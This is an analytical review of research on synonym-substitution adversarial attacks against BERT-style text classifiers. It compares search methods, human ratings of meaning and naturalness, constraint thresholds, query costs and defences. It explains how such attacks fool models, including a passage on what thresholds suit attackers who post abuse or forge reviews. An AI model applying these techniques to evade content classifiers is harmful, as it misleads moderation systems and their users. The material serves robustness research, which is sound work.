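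Zhu and colleagues didn't ask people to rate the sentences, and their own example leaves some doubt about whether BeamAttack preserves meaning. The original review praised an "enormous feeling of empathy" for a play's characters. TextFooler changed this to an "enormous foreboding of empathy for its specs" and introduced a third error elsewhere in the sentence. BeamAttack changed only "empathy" to "pity". The result is fluent, but feeling pity for the characters is slightly different from feeling empathy for them.

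### Later comparisons in a fixed search space

Several teams have since followed the rule of testing a new search in the search space of the attack it competes with. Their results confirm that particle swarm wastes most of its queries. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, built a cheaper word ranking. A separate model, trained on other data, estimates which words matter, and the attack groups similar candidates so that it queries only one from each group. Against BERT on Yelp, with HowNet substitutes, it compared with particle swarm as follows:

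| Search | Success | Queries | Words changed | Increase in grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | 93.2% | 73,307 | 10.8% | 0.30% |
| Cheaper ranking | 91.6% | 554 | 7.8% | 0.15% |

The ranking that needed fewer queries used less than a hundredth as many as the other. Its success rate was 1.6 points lower, but it was better on every other measure. The same method produced somewhat lower quality than PWWS. On IMDB reviews, it used 563 queries instead of 1,584 but changed 7.5% of the words instead of 5.2%. When Maheshwary and colleagues replaced their ranking with a random order, the share of changed words rose to 13.3% for about the same number of queries. In a large search space, a good order evidently improves quality a lot, even when it has little effect on the success rate.

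Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, showed that an attack can use fewer queries and also change fewer words. Their method, Bayesian optimisation, fits a statistical model to the results of all queries so far and uses it to predict which candidates are worth trying next. The searches in the 2020 benchmark mostly discard the results of earlier queries. After its first success, the attack uses further queries to look for a version with fewer changes, which none of the earlier searches do.

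Lee and colleagues compared their attack with PWWS on AG News items, using BERT as the victim and WordNet substitutes for both attacks. On the 262 texts where both succeeded, their attack changed 14.0% of the words with 154 queries, while PWWS changed 17.8% with 311. Their attack's model takes computing time that query counts don't include, but the attack was still faster than PWWS in a timed test against a larger victim.

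These numbers don't measure how natural the text sounds, as one of the paper's examples shows. In a restaurant review that began "Food is fantastic and exceptionally clean!", TextFooler changed four words, including "exceptionally" to "awfully". The new attack changed only two, but produced a sentence that hardly anyone would write: "Food is gorgeous and exceptionally unpolluted!"

*BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research* (Ghosh and Rusert, 2024) shortens the ranking step with a binary search. The method removes each half of the text in turn, keeps the half whose removal affects the victim model more, and splits it again until one word remains. For a text of $W$ words, this takes about $2\log_2 W$ queries instead of $W$. On IMDB reviews, it found a first word after 17 queries on average, while ordinary ranking needed 231. However, in 583 of 1,000 reviews, the first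 ten words it found did not include the top word of the full ranking. In attacks on Yelp reviews, it used 32% fewer queries but lost 5 points of effectiveness.

Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, recovered most of that loss by splitting the text coarsely at first and ranking word by word only within the most important part. They used the same WordNet substitution throughout and attacked six models, from a small BERT to Llama 3, a large language model from 2024. Their best variant against the small BERT cut the queries from 425 to 362 on IMDB reviews, while success fell from 99% to 98% and the share of changed words rose from 7% to 9%. The largest reduction against Llama 3 was from 430 queries to 415, again with 9% of words changed instead of 7%. Ordinary ranking misled Llama 3 on 98% of the reviews, about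 as often as it misled the small BERT and with almost the same number of queries. Belde and colleagues did not have anyone read the altered texts either.

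## Stricter rules for two attacks: the 2020 re-evaluation

Morris and colleagues had human readers judge the output of two well-known attacks, TextFooler and the genetic attack, whereas the benchmark of search methods scored its sentences only with programs. They then tightened TextFooler's constraints until the average reader agreed that the sentences kept their meaning, and counted how often the stricter attack still fooled the victim model.

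TextFooler attacked BERT on IMDB reviews, Yelp reviews and short film reviews, and the genetic attack targeted an LSTM on IMDB. Morris and colleagues drew 100 successful examples at random from each combination of attack and dataset, and collected ten ratings per example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

### Asking about meaning instead of similarity

Mechanical Turk offers a template for comparing two sentences, with answers from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar". Morris and colleagues object to this kind of question because changing a few words can alter the meaning of a text that still looks similar. The problem is probably worse in long texts, since swapping ten words in a 200-word review leaves 95% of it unchanged.

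They therefore showed both versions side by side, highlighted the differences, and asked how strongly workers agreed that "the changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning". They don't report ratings of the same sentences under both questions, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Workers may misread even the better question. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked almost the same question about single pairs of words. In a trial run, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence, apparently because they were judging whether both words fit the same sentence. Hauser and colleagues added a warning that used this example, and mixed in test pairs such as "sofa" and "couch" to catch careless workers.

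TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70 on the scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Both are well below the proposed minimum of 4. An average near 3 means readers were unsure whether the examples kept the original meaning. In one failure, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

The gap between the two attacks is hard to interpret because they were tested against different models and on only partly the same texts. On IMDB alone, TextFooler averaged 3.41. Morris and colleagues suggest that TextFooler did better because it also checks the similarity of whole sentences, which the genetic attack doesn't, but later measurements by Hauser and colleagues cast doubt on this explanation.

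The workers did not agree closely with each other either. On average, 5.09 of the ten chose the most popular of the five answers, compared with about 3.8 if they had clicked at random. One person's rating of a sentence is therefore weak evidence, though the average of ten ratings is still usable.

### Grammar and suspicion

Morris and colleagues checked grammar with a program, LanguageTool, rather than human readers, because grammar follows rules. It found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. The rate was higher on long texts (61.2% on Yelp) than on the short movie reviews (28.3%), as one would expect when more words change.

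Many of these errors are ones people rarely make. The table gives the number of errors of each of four kinds in 3,115 pairs of original and altered texts.

| Error | Example from an altered text | Originals | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verb form after "can't", "didn't" and similar | "i can't compares friday" | 25 | 328 |
| "A" before a plural | "a grates, lanky flick" | 20 | 294 |
| Wrong verb form after "to" | "want to knew" | 2 | 123 |
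| Pronoun followed directly by an "-ing" form | "we wanting" | 3 | 112 |

Most of these errors seem to have the same cause. In the embeddings, "knew" lies close to "know", so the attack treats another form of the same word as a synonym. The meaning hardly changes, but a reader immediately notices that something is wrong.

In the test of suspicion, workers told real film reviews from ones altered by TextFooler with 69.2% accuracy, against 50% for pure guessing. Morris and colleagues used only the short film reviews, about 20 words each, because judging long ones takes too much time. The full counts are more informative than the accuracy:

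| | Judged real | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|
| Real reviews | 814 | 186 |
| Altered reviews | 430 | 570 |

Workers took altered reviews for real 43% of the time. They also judged 18.6% of the real ones to be altered, perhaps because the dataset's reviews are all in lower case and often only fragments. When they called a review altered, they were right 75.4% of the time. Morris and colleagues conclude that some altered reviews pass unnoticed while others are easy to spot. That is plausible, but these pooled counts can't confirm it, because they would be the same if 43% of readers had taken each altered review for real.

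### Choosing stricter thresholds

Morris and colleagues next looked for constraints that match readers' judgments. They kept TextFooler's search, changed three of its tests, and called the result TFAdjusted.

The first concerns single words. Workers saw pairs of words and rated whether replacing the first with the second generally preserves a sentence's meaning. Morris and colleagues grouped the answers by the words' cosine similarity in the counter-fitted embeddings and settled on a minimum of 0.9. TextFooler had accepted 0.5. The genetic attack limits the distance between words instead, but for vectors $u$ and $v$ of length 1 this is the same test, because

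$$\lVert u-v\rVert^2 = 2-2\cos(u,v)$$

This conversion turns its limit into a minimum similarity of 0.75. The attack with the stricter similarity threshold therefore got the lower ratings, which is another sign that something besides this threshold contributed to the difference in ratings.

For whole sentences, they fixed the word threshold at 0.9 and generated examples with minimum sentence similarities of 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. Ten workers rated each of 100 examples per setting. At 0.98, the workers agreed on average that the examples kept the original meaning.

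The 0.98 threshold applies to scores from a version of BERT trained to judge sentence similarity, not to scores from the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses. On a standard test of agreement with human similarity scores, the BERT encoder reaches a correlation of 0.865 and the Universal Sentence Encoder 0.782. The same score can mean different degrees of similarity in the two encoders, so a threshold for one can't simply be applied to the other. The guide to Morris and colleagues' published code describes 0.98 as a threshold for the Universal Sentence Encoder, which contradicts the paper and could mislead anyone who reuses the number.

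The third change was to reject any candidate in which LanguageTool found a new error.

TextAttack's documentation page *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints* now recommends using human ratings to set thresholds in this way.

### Most of the success disappears

All the attacked models in this table are BERT classifiers. MNLI covers the same task as SNLI. Nobody rated the meaning of the examples from either dataset.

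| | IMDB | Yelp | Film reviews | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | – | – |
| Meaning, adjusted attack | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | – | – |
| Examples with added errors, TextFooler | 52.8% | 61.2% | 28.3% | 26.7% | 20.1% |
| Success, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Success, adjusted attack | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |

On film reviews, the success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6%, and on Yelp from 93.2% to 5.3%. The average rating rose by 0.65 to 0.89 points, reaching the proposed minimum of 4 on two datasets and just missing it on Yelp. The judges' accuracy in spotting altered film reviews fell from 69.2% to 58.8%, which is less than half as far above chance as before.

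The adjusted attack added no grammatical errors by LanguageTool's count, because the same program had already rejected every sentence that contained one. A reader might still find some. LanguageTool also works poorly on the film reviews, which are in lower case with odd spacing.

A typical example that passed the stricter rules is "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." Replacing "film" with "films" switched BERT's label from negative to positive. Readers would hardly notice the change, and the sentence still advises them to skip the film.

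However, the before-and-after ratings cover different sets of reviews. TextFooler misled BERT on nearly nine in ten film reviews, and the adjusted attack did so on about one in ten. The second group presumably contains the easy cases, where one or two mild substitutions were enough, so TextFooler might have produced better-than-average sentences for those reviews too. If workers had also rated TextFooler's versions of the same reviews, it would be clear how much the constraints improved the sentences and how much they only selected reviews that were easier to attack.

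In ten randomly chosen attempts on film reviews, TextFooler succeeded nine times and the adjusted attack once. Many of the examples that the new constraints ruled out were poor: "hardly memorable" had become "just memorable", and "beautifully articulated portrayals" had become "terribly jointed portrayals". But TextFooler also misled BERT by changing "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which most readers would probably accept, and the adjusted attack failed on that review. In the only text where both attacks succeeded, TextFooler changed a film's "clever bits" to "clever smithereens", and the adjusted attack changed them to "clever traits".

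### The effect of each constraint

Morris and colleagues then removed one constraint at a time. These are the success rates:

| Constraint removed | IMDB | Yelp | Film reviews | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| Grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Sentence similarity | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| Word similarity | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |

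The word test accounts for most of the drop in the attacks' success. This fits the finding by Berger and colleagues that a word has, on average, less than one neighbour with a similarity of 0.9 or more, so an attack often has no replacement word to try.

Without the word test, the attack misled BERT on 87.1% of IMDB reviews, even though every sentence still had to reach a similarity of 0.98. On the short film reviews, it succeeded only 52.9% of the time. As with BERTScore, one bad substitute barely changes the score of a long text, so a seemingly strict sentence-level threshold may allow almost any substitute in a long review but make the attack much harder on a text of 20 words.

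The grammar check lowers success by at most 1.8 points, apparently because few ungrammatical candidates remain after the other two tests.

### Training on the better examples

One use of adversarial examples is to train the victim model on them so that it resists later attacks. If a model learns the wrong patterns from poor sentences, the stricter attack should produce better training data.

Morris and colleagues ran both attacks on a training set of 9,595 film reviews. TextFooler produced 7,382 examples and the adjusted attack produced 825. They added each set separately to the original data and trained BERT for ten rounds, repeating this five times with different random starting points. Accuracy on ordinary reviews dropped slightly with TextFooler's examples and rose slightly with the adjusted attack's. Neither set made BERT significantly harder to attack.

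The difference in accuracy may come from the number of examples rather than their quality. One set was nine times as large as the other, and a training set in which four in ten texts are artificial may lower accuracy even if the sentences are good. A fair test would have used 825 examples from each attack.

Morris and colleagues found no improvement in robustness, as did the genetic attack's inventors, but Jin and colleagues had reported an improvement for TextFooler. Robustness varied a lot between random starting points and even between training rounds, and Morris and colleagues suspect that Jin and colleagues trained only one model of each kind and got lucky.

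Hauser and colleagues got mixed results with far more data. Training on about 103,000 TextFooler examples lowered the attack's success rate on AG News from 85.0% to 56.2%. On Yelp, the rate was 95.1% after training on about 179,000 examples, compared with 90.5% without that training.

### The same constraints with a slower search

Morris and colleagues tested whether TextFooler's higher reported success rate was due to its search method. They replaced its search with the genetic attack's and ran it once with the original constraints and once with the strict ones. What they call TextFooler's "greedy" search is the word importance ranking described earlier. They attacked BERT on 1,000 film reviews.

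| Constraints and search | Queries per text | Success | Words changed | Meaning | Judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose, ranking | 77.0 | 91.1% | 18.9% | – | – |
| Loose, genetic | 3,225.7 | 95.0% | 17.2% | – | – |
| Strict, ranking | 27.1 | 10.6% | 11.1% | 4.06 | 58.8% |
| Strict, genetic | 4,431.6 | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4.11 | 56.9% |

The genetic search succeeds more often under both sets of constraints, so TextFooler owed its higher success rate to its looser rules.

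Under the strict rules, the genetic search used 164 times as many queries as the other search. Its meaning score was 0.05 higher, the judges' accuracy was 1.9 points lower, and it misled BERT on about 14 more reviews in a thousand. With 100 rated examples per search, the first two differences are small enough to be chance. This is the only direct test with readers of whether the slower of these two searches produces better sentences, and it found no clear benefit. Tightening the constraints changed the meaning score by more than half a point.

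(Some of these figures disagree with the earlier ones. For film reviews, the adjusted attack's meaning score is 4.18 in one place and 4.06 in the other, and TextFooler's success rate is 86.6% and 91.1%. None of the conclusions depends on which is right.)

### Queries per valid example

These figures can be used to estimate roughly how the strict rules change the number of queries needed per valid example. An example is valid here if it misleads BERT and readers agree on average that it keeps the meaning. The number of queries needed is $q/(sv)$, where $q$ is the number of queries per text, $s$ is the success rate and $v$ is the share of successes that are valid.

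The formula needs a $q$ that includes failed attempts. The TextAttack library stores a query count for every attempt, and a later copy of its code leaves out of the average only the inputs that the victim misclassified before the attack, so failures count. Morris and colleagues used version 0.2.10 from 2020, and the estimate assumes that this version counted in the same way. Their results suggest that it did, because the genetic search used more queries under the strict rules although it had far fewer sentences to explore. This would be expected if most of the attempts failed and ran until the limit.

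Dividing $q$ by $s$ gives the queries per success:

- Loose rules, ranking: 77.0 / 0.911, or about 85
- Loose rules, genetic search: 3,225.7 / 0.950, or about 3,400
- Strict rules, ranking: 27.1 / 0.106, or about 256
- Strict rules, genetic search: 4,431.6 / 0.120, or about 36,900

With the ranking search, each successful attack takes three times as many queries under the strict rules. The strict rules therefore reduce the number of queries per valid example only if they more than triple the share of successful attacks that are valid.

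Morris and colleagues report average ratings, not the share of examples that reached 4, so $v$ has to come from an assumption. Suppose that the examples' ratings follow a bell curve around the means for film reviews, 3.37 under the loose rules and 4.18 under the strict ones. The answer then depends on how widely the ratings spread:

| Assumed standard deviation | Valid, loose | Valid, strict | Queries per valid example, loose | Queries per valid example, strict |
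|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 10% | 64% | 810 | 400 |
| 0.6 points | 15% | 62% | 580 | 410 |
| 0.8 points | 22% | 59% | 390 | 430 |

The break-even point is a spread of about three quarters of a point. The strict attack may therefore take somewhat less or somewhat more computation per valid example, but either way the difference is much smaller than the sharp drop in the success rate suggests. The comparison of searches needs no such assumption. The strict genetic search would take less computation per valid example than the strict ranking search only if its successes were 144 times as likely to be valid, and the ratings rule that out.

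An attacker with a limited supply of texts needs as many valid examples from them as possible. With a spread of 0.6, a thousand attempts give about 134 valid examples under the loose rules and about 65 under the strict ones. The loose rules yield twice as many, but a person has to pick them out from nearly 800 invalid ones. Morris and colleagues paid six cents per answer and collected ten answers per text, for a total of 60 cents per text. At that price, finding one valid example costs about $4.10 under the loose rules and $0.97 under the strict ones. For anyone who needs checked examples, such as a researcher building a test set, the checking probably costs more than the queries.

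### Judging the substitutes one at a time

Morris and colleagues had readers rate whole texts from two attacks, only one of them against BERT. Hauser and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, studied four attacks on BERT and had people rate the individual word substitutions. For each attack, workers rated 100 word pairs shown alone and 100 shown inside an 11-word text fragment. They used a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 meant "somewhat agree" that the meaning is preserved. The texts were AG News items and Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words.

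| Attack | Source of substitutes | Rating, words alone | Rating, in context | Share above 5, in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted embeddings | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | Masked language model | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

PWWS's score drops by more than a point when readers see the context. Readers who see only the two words can think of a sense in which they are synonyms, but WordNet's synonym often has the wrong sense for the sentence.

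The two attacks that use a masked language model gain a little from context but stay far below the others. A word has at most a handful of synonyms, so a list of 48 or 50 suggestions must consist mostly of words that fit the sentence but mean something else. The attack picks the word that most lowers the victim model's score for the correct label. If the model is reasonably accurate, that will often be a word that changes which label is correct. A longer list makes the attack more likely to succeed and such substitutions more common.

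BERT-Attack lets the language model see the original word when generating substitutes, while BAE hides it, which may explain why BAE has the lowest ratings. BAE also had the strictest sentence-similarity threshold of the four attacks, 0.936 in the version that Hauser and colleagues ran, but this evidently did not keep out bad substitutes. When they also required a word similarity of at least 0.5, BERT-Attack's success on AG News fell from 79.4% to 20.7%, and BAE's from 14.3% to 0.3%, because very few of the model's suggestions were even loose synonyms.

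*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) also finds that a large share of the substitutes from four common sources are ungrammatical or change the meaning. Filters based on word or sentence similarity fail to remove many of them.

### From single words to whole texts

Hauser and colleagues then estimated how many complete adversarial texts are valid. They call a text valid only if every one of its substitutions scores above a threshold. If a share $p$ of all substitutions passes, and a share $p(i)$ of the successful texts contains exactly $i$ substitutions, the valid share is about

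$$\sum_i p(i)\,p^{\,i}$$

For TextFooler, $p$ is 0.24, so the probability that a text is valid is 24% with one substitution, 5.8% with two and 1.4% with three. TextFooler changed about a quarter of the words in AG News items, which average 44 words, so most of its texts add almost nothing to the sum. With a threshold of 5, the estimates are about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, below 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. The paper's headline figure, that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks do not preserve the meaning, comes from these estimates.

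The formula treats the substitutions in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate of the share of valid texts too high, because the last substitution in a text is usually milder than the rest, and because several small changes together may disturb a reader more than each does alone. But good substitutions probably cluster, since some texts are full of words with close synonyms and others have none, and this would make the estimate too low. Suppose substitutions pass 44% of the time in half of the texts and 4% of the time in the other half. The average is still 24%, but 9.8% of texts with two changes are valid, not 5.8%, and 4.3% of texts with three changes are valid, not 1.4%.

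The definition is also much stricter than asking whether the correct label has changed. One odd word makes a whole film review fail, even if every reader could tell that the critic liked the film. In the genetic attack's original test, 92.3% of volunteers' answers matched the original sentiment. The figures of 1% to 4% are best read as a rough estimate of how many texts contain no bad substitution, not of how many texts readers would still label correctly.

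If only 4% of TextFooler's examples were valid, the estimate above would rise to about 2,100 queries per valid example. The strict attack would then need far fewer queries than TextFooler for each valid example, although the 4% comes from longer texts and a harder test than those assumed in the estimate.

### A sentence test that did almost nothing

Hauser and colleagues measured how much TextFooler gains by comparing each candidate with the latest altered version of the text instead of the original. Their table of success rates against BERT also covers several settings between the loose original and the very strict thresholds of 2020:

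| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.88, compared with the latest version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.88, compared with the original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85, compared with the original | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90, compared with the original | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90, compared with the original | 7.5% | 11.1% |

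As published, TextFooler's sentence test lowered its success rate by less than four points. The same threshold applied to the original text lowered the rate by 60 points on AG News and 41 on Yelp. So Morris and colleagues are probably wrong that TextFooler got better ratings because it tests whole sentences, or at least this can't explain much of the difference.

Hauser and colleagues object to the thresholds of 0.90 and 0.98 because workers accepted many substitutions with lower scores. Their objection seems right for 0.90, the word threshold, and "presentable" for "passable" looks like an acceptable substitution with a lower score. A threshold chosen so that the average example is acceptable will exclude good sentences and admit bad ones. Their objection to 0.98 is weaker because they compare it with scores from Google's encoder, while Morris and colleagues set it for a different encoder.

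### Is BERT robust?

Hauser and colleagues conclude that BERT is much more robust than the research on attacks suggests. Besides the ratings, they cite the rarity of most of TextFooler's substitutes. On Yelp, the median original word occurs 4,240 times in the training data, and the median substitute occurs 19 times. A classifier can't learn what a word implies about a restaurant from so few examples.

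They therefore trained BERT on texts in which up to 40% of the words were replaced with random neighbours from the embeddings. This requires no attack and took 9 hours on Yelp, compared with 57 hours for generating TextFooler examples and training on them. It reduced TextFooler's success rate from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp and from 85.0% to 52.4% on AG News, with almost no change in accuracy on ordinary texts.

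A second defence classifies eight randomly altered copies of each incoming text and adds up the outputs. With both defences, TextFooler's success fell below 5% on both datasets. This figure overstates the defence's strength, because Hauser and colleagues ran the attack against the model alone and applied the eight copies only to the finished examples. The attack therefore could not search for sentences that still fool the model after the random changes. They acknowledge this limitation and expect that the complete system would still be hard to attack, but they did not test it.

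Morris and colleagues' own conclusion is narrower: models are relatively robust to current synonym substitution when attacks must preserve meaning and grammar. An attacker can also misspell words, insert new ones or rephrase the whole sentence, and a low success rate for synonym substitution doesn't show how well models resist those attacks. Morris and colleagues leave open how BERT would fare against paraphrases that keep the meaning.

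The right thresholds also depend on the attacker's goal. Someone who posts abuse needs readers to feel insulted, and an odd phrase like "clever smithereens" would not prevent that. TextFooler's loose rules fit this attacker better, and by those rules BERT is not robust at all. Someone who forges a product review has to convince a suspicious reader, so something like the strict rules applies. For this attacker, a 0.9 threshold would slightly understate the danger, because it also excludes substitutions that the reader would have accepted.

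Even under the strict rules, it is hard to call BERT robust. The adjusted attack changed BERT's classification of 13.9% of the IMDB reviews it attempted, mostly by using near-synonyms that readers accept. A human reader would not reverse an opinion of a film because "film" had become "films". Hauser and colleagues argue that researchers would learn more from a success rate of 10% to 20% with valid examples and a good analysis than from one of 80% to 90% with nonsensical words.

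## People against algorithms: the 2021 crowdworker experiment

Under the strict rules of 2020, attacks on BERT rarely succeeded. Either BERT withstands most substitutions that keep the meaning, or good substitutions exist that the programs fail to find but a person who understands the text might. To test this, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) paid people to attack a classifier by hand and ran four automated attacks on the same film reviews (*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*).

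### The task

The 43 participants were experienced Mechanical Turk workers. Their target was RoBERTa, trained on IMDB reviews, which labels 93.8% of the test reviews correctly. They worked through three exercises before the main task, with four texts in each step:

| Step | Share of texts that had the intended effect on the classifier |
|---|---|
| Write a film review with a given sentiment | 90% |
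| Write a review that the classifier gets wrong | 80% |
| Change words in an existing review, with no other rules | 86% |
| Change words in an existing review, keeping its meaning and grammar | 49% |

The last row describes the main task. Two submissions failed for technical reasons, which left 170 reviews. Workers could replace single words but not insert or delete any, and they saw the classifier's new prediction after every change. Colours marked each word's importance, calculated as in the ranking by unknown word. Workers could undo changes and switch the colours off. They had to submit at least 15 changes before moving on to the next review.

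Telling crowdworkers to keep the meaning and grammar cut their success rate from 86% to 49%. Researchers who work on language models also tried the task and did even worse.

The experiment used four automated attacks. TextFooler and BAE rank words by importance, while the faster genetic attack and particle swarm are population searches. All four came from the TextAttack library and used its default settings. BAE, like the crowdworkers, could only replace words.

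Two other groups of 120 people then rated the resulting texts from 1 to 5, one group for sentiment and the other for naturalness. On average, 3.55 people rated each text. For a successful human attack, they rated the first version that misled the classifier. A text counted as keeping its sentiment if its average rating fell on the correct side of 3.

### The results

| Attacker | Success | Successes that kept their sentiment | Queries | Words changed | Loss of naturalness | Reviews with added grammar errors |
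|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 10.9 | 7.5% | 0.50 | 34.7% |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 | 6.9% | −0.16 | 37.1% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 | 8.4% | 0.67 | 56.5% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 | 4.0% | 0.20 | 92.4% |
| Particle swarm | 100% | 82% | 140,956 | 5.4% | 0.17 | 22.4% |

The columns for queries, words changed and naturalness cover only successful examples that kept their sentiment. The loss of naturalness is the original's rating minus the altered version's, so the genetic attack's negative value means readers rated its texts slightly more natural than the originals. This difference is probably due to chance, since the average covers at most 56 texts and the losses vary widely between them.

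The crowdworkers did worst at preserving sentiment. More than 40% of their reviews that fooled the classifier no longer expressed the original opinion of the film. The live feedback may be partly responsible, because it immediately showed workers when a word affected the classifier but not when it changed the review's sentiment.

The sentiment test is also lenient, because readers can still recognize the critic's opinion in a long review that contains several bad substitutions. In this experiment 93% of TextFooler's texts pass, although Hauser and colleagues estimated that only about 4% of its texts contain no bad substitution. Mozes and colleagues also left out 80 texts whose average rating was exactly 3. Readers could not tell which way these reviews leaned, so an attacker would have to count them as failures, and the shares in the table are probably somewhat too high.

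In *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022) later analysed the same data, looking only at altered reviews that had kept their sentiment. Workers had changed "bad" to "great" and "love" to "hate" in these reviews, and particle swarm had changed "positive" to "negative" and "awful" to "awesome". Reviews could therefore pass the sentiment test even though some of their sentences meant the opposite of what the critic wrote.

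### One review in five versions

One of the reviews recommends a film to people who have trouble sleeping. It calls the film "one of the dullest movies" its writer has ever seen, and ends with the writer going back to a nap. It has 87 words. The five attackers changed it as follows:

| Version | Changes | Classifier's label | Naturalness | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | Negative | 4.5 | 1.9 |
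| Human worker | 7 words, including "dullest" to "simplest" | Positive | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Genetic attack | 14 words, including "pop" to "dad" | Negative | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| BAE | "dullest" to "liest" | Positive | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| TextFooler | "dullest" to "neatest" | Positive | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Particle swarm | "dullest" to "deepest" | Positive | 4.3 | 1.0 |

Three of the programs needed to change only one word, and all three changed the same one. The human worker changed that word and six others. Some of those six replacements were close synonyms, such as "difficulty" for "trouble". Others were slightly off, such as "break" for an afternoon "nap" in a text about someone who can't sleep.

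The genetic attack left "dullest" unchanged. It replaced "pop" with "dad", because "pop" can also mean a father, which produced "dad in this movie". The altered review also praised the film's "electricity airplanes". After 14 changes, the classifier still labelled the review negative. Because the attack failed, the text's very low naturalness rating of 1.5 is not included in the genetic attack's good average in the results table.

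TextFooler's version calls the film one of the "neatest" the writer has seen. Readers could still tell from the rest of the review that the writer was bored, and perhaps took the praise as sarcasm. They rated this version's sentiment 1.0, more negative than the original's 1.9. A more positive adjective can hardly have made the review more negative, so the 0.9 gap must come largely from having different raters for each version. Differences of a few tenths between the naturalness ratings therefore mean little for a single review.

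BAE's "liest" is not a word. BERT splits rare words into fragments, and BAE evidently inserted a fragment in place of a whole word. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin found other fragments in BAE's other reviews, including "inger", "eses" and "udge". Fragments are probably the main reason why BAE's reviews averaged 15.0 grammar errors, compared with 10.8 in the originals and at most 11.7 for any other attacker. The attack as originally designed may not have had this fault, because a comment in TextAttack's source code quotes one of BAE's inventors as saying that they filtered out fragments and kept only whole words.

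### Do more queries make the text more natural?

Among successful examples, the two population searches, the genetic attack and particle swarm, lost significantly less naturalness than TextFooler. Taken alone, this result seems to favour slow searches. Mozes and colleagues express the differences as Cohen's $d$, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual values, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. Compared with TextFooler, $d$ was 0.65 for the genetic attack and 0.38 for particle swarm.

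BAE used the fewest queries of the four programs, yet it did not differ significantly in naturalness from either population search. Particle swarm made about 480 times as many queries as BAE and lost 0.17 points of naturalness, compared with 0.20 for BAE. If more queries improved naturalness, particle swarm should have done much better.

BAE's good result is partly a matter of which texts it covers. BAE succeeded on only 43% of the reviews, typically after changing few words. On the reviews where it failed, it had changed 9.6% of the words and the loss of naturalness was 1.30 points. Averaging over successes and failures brings the comparison closer to the same set of reviews for every attacker:

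| Attacker | Loss of naturalness, successes | Loss of naturalness, all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| People | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Genetic attack | −0.16 | 0.32 |
| TextFooler | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| BAE | 0.20 | 0.89 |

BAE is the worst by this count and particle swarm is the best, so the slow searches again look better. The comparison is somewhat unfair to BAE and the genetic attack, because a failing attack keeps changing words until it runs out of options, and nobody would use the resulting text. The comparison still suggests that BAE's text would have lost more naturalness if BAE had succeeded as often as particle swarm.

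Neither version of the comparison can show whether the search method made the difference, because the attacks also differ in where they get their substitutes and which substitutions they forbid. In TextAttack, the library by Morris and colleagues, the particle swarm attack does not apply TextFooler's similarity and part-of-speech checks. Because of such differences, TextAttack's documentation advises against directly comparing its ready-made attacks.

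Success rates varied widely even between attacks with the same type of search. TextFooler and BAE share a search method, but TextFooler succeeded on 99.4% of the reviews and BAE on 43.0%. The two population searches succeeded on 100% and 38.2%. The lower rate, from the genetic search, probably comes from its constraints, which include a cap on the share of words it may change. Under equal constraints, it had misled BERT slightly more often than TextFooler's ranking.

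Particle swarm's naturalness probably has a similar explanation. In this experiment it had its own large supply of substitutes from HowNet and no similarity tests, so it could mislead the classifier after changing 5.4% of the words, while TextFooler needed to change 8.4%. In the benchmark of search methods, where it followed the same rules as the other methods, it raised perplexity on long reviews more than plain ranking did.

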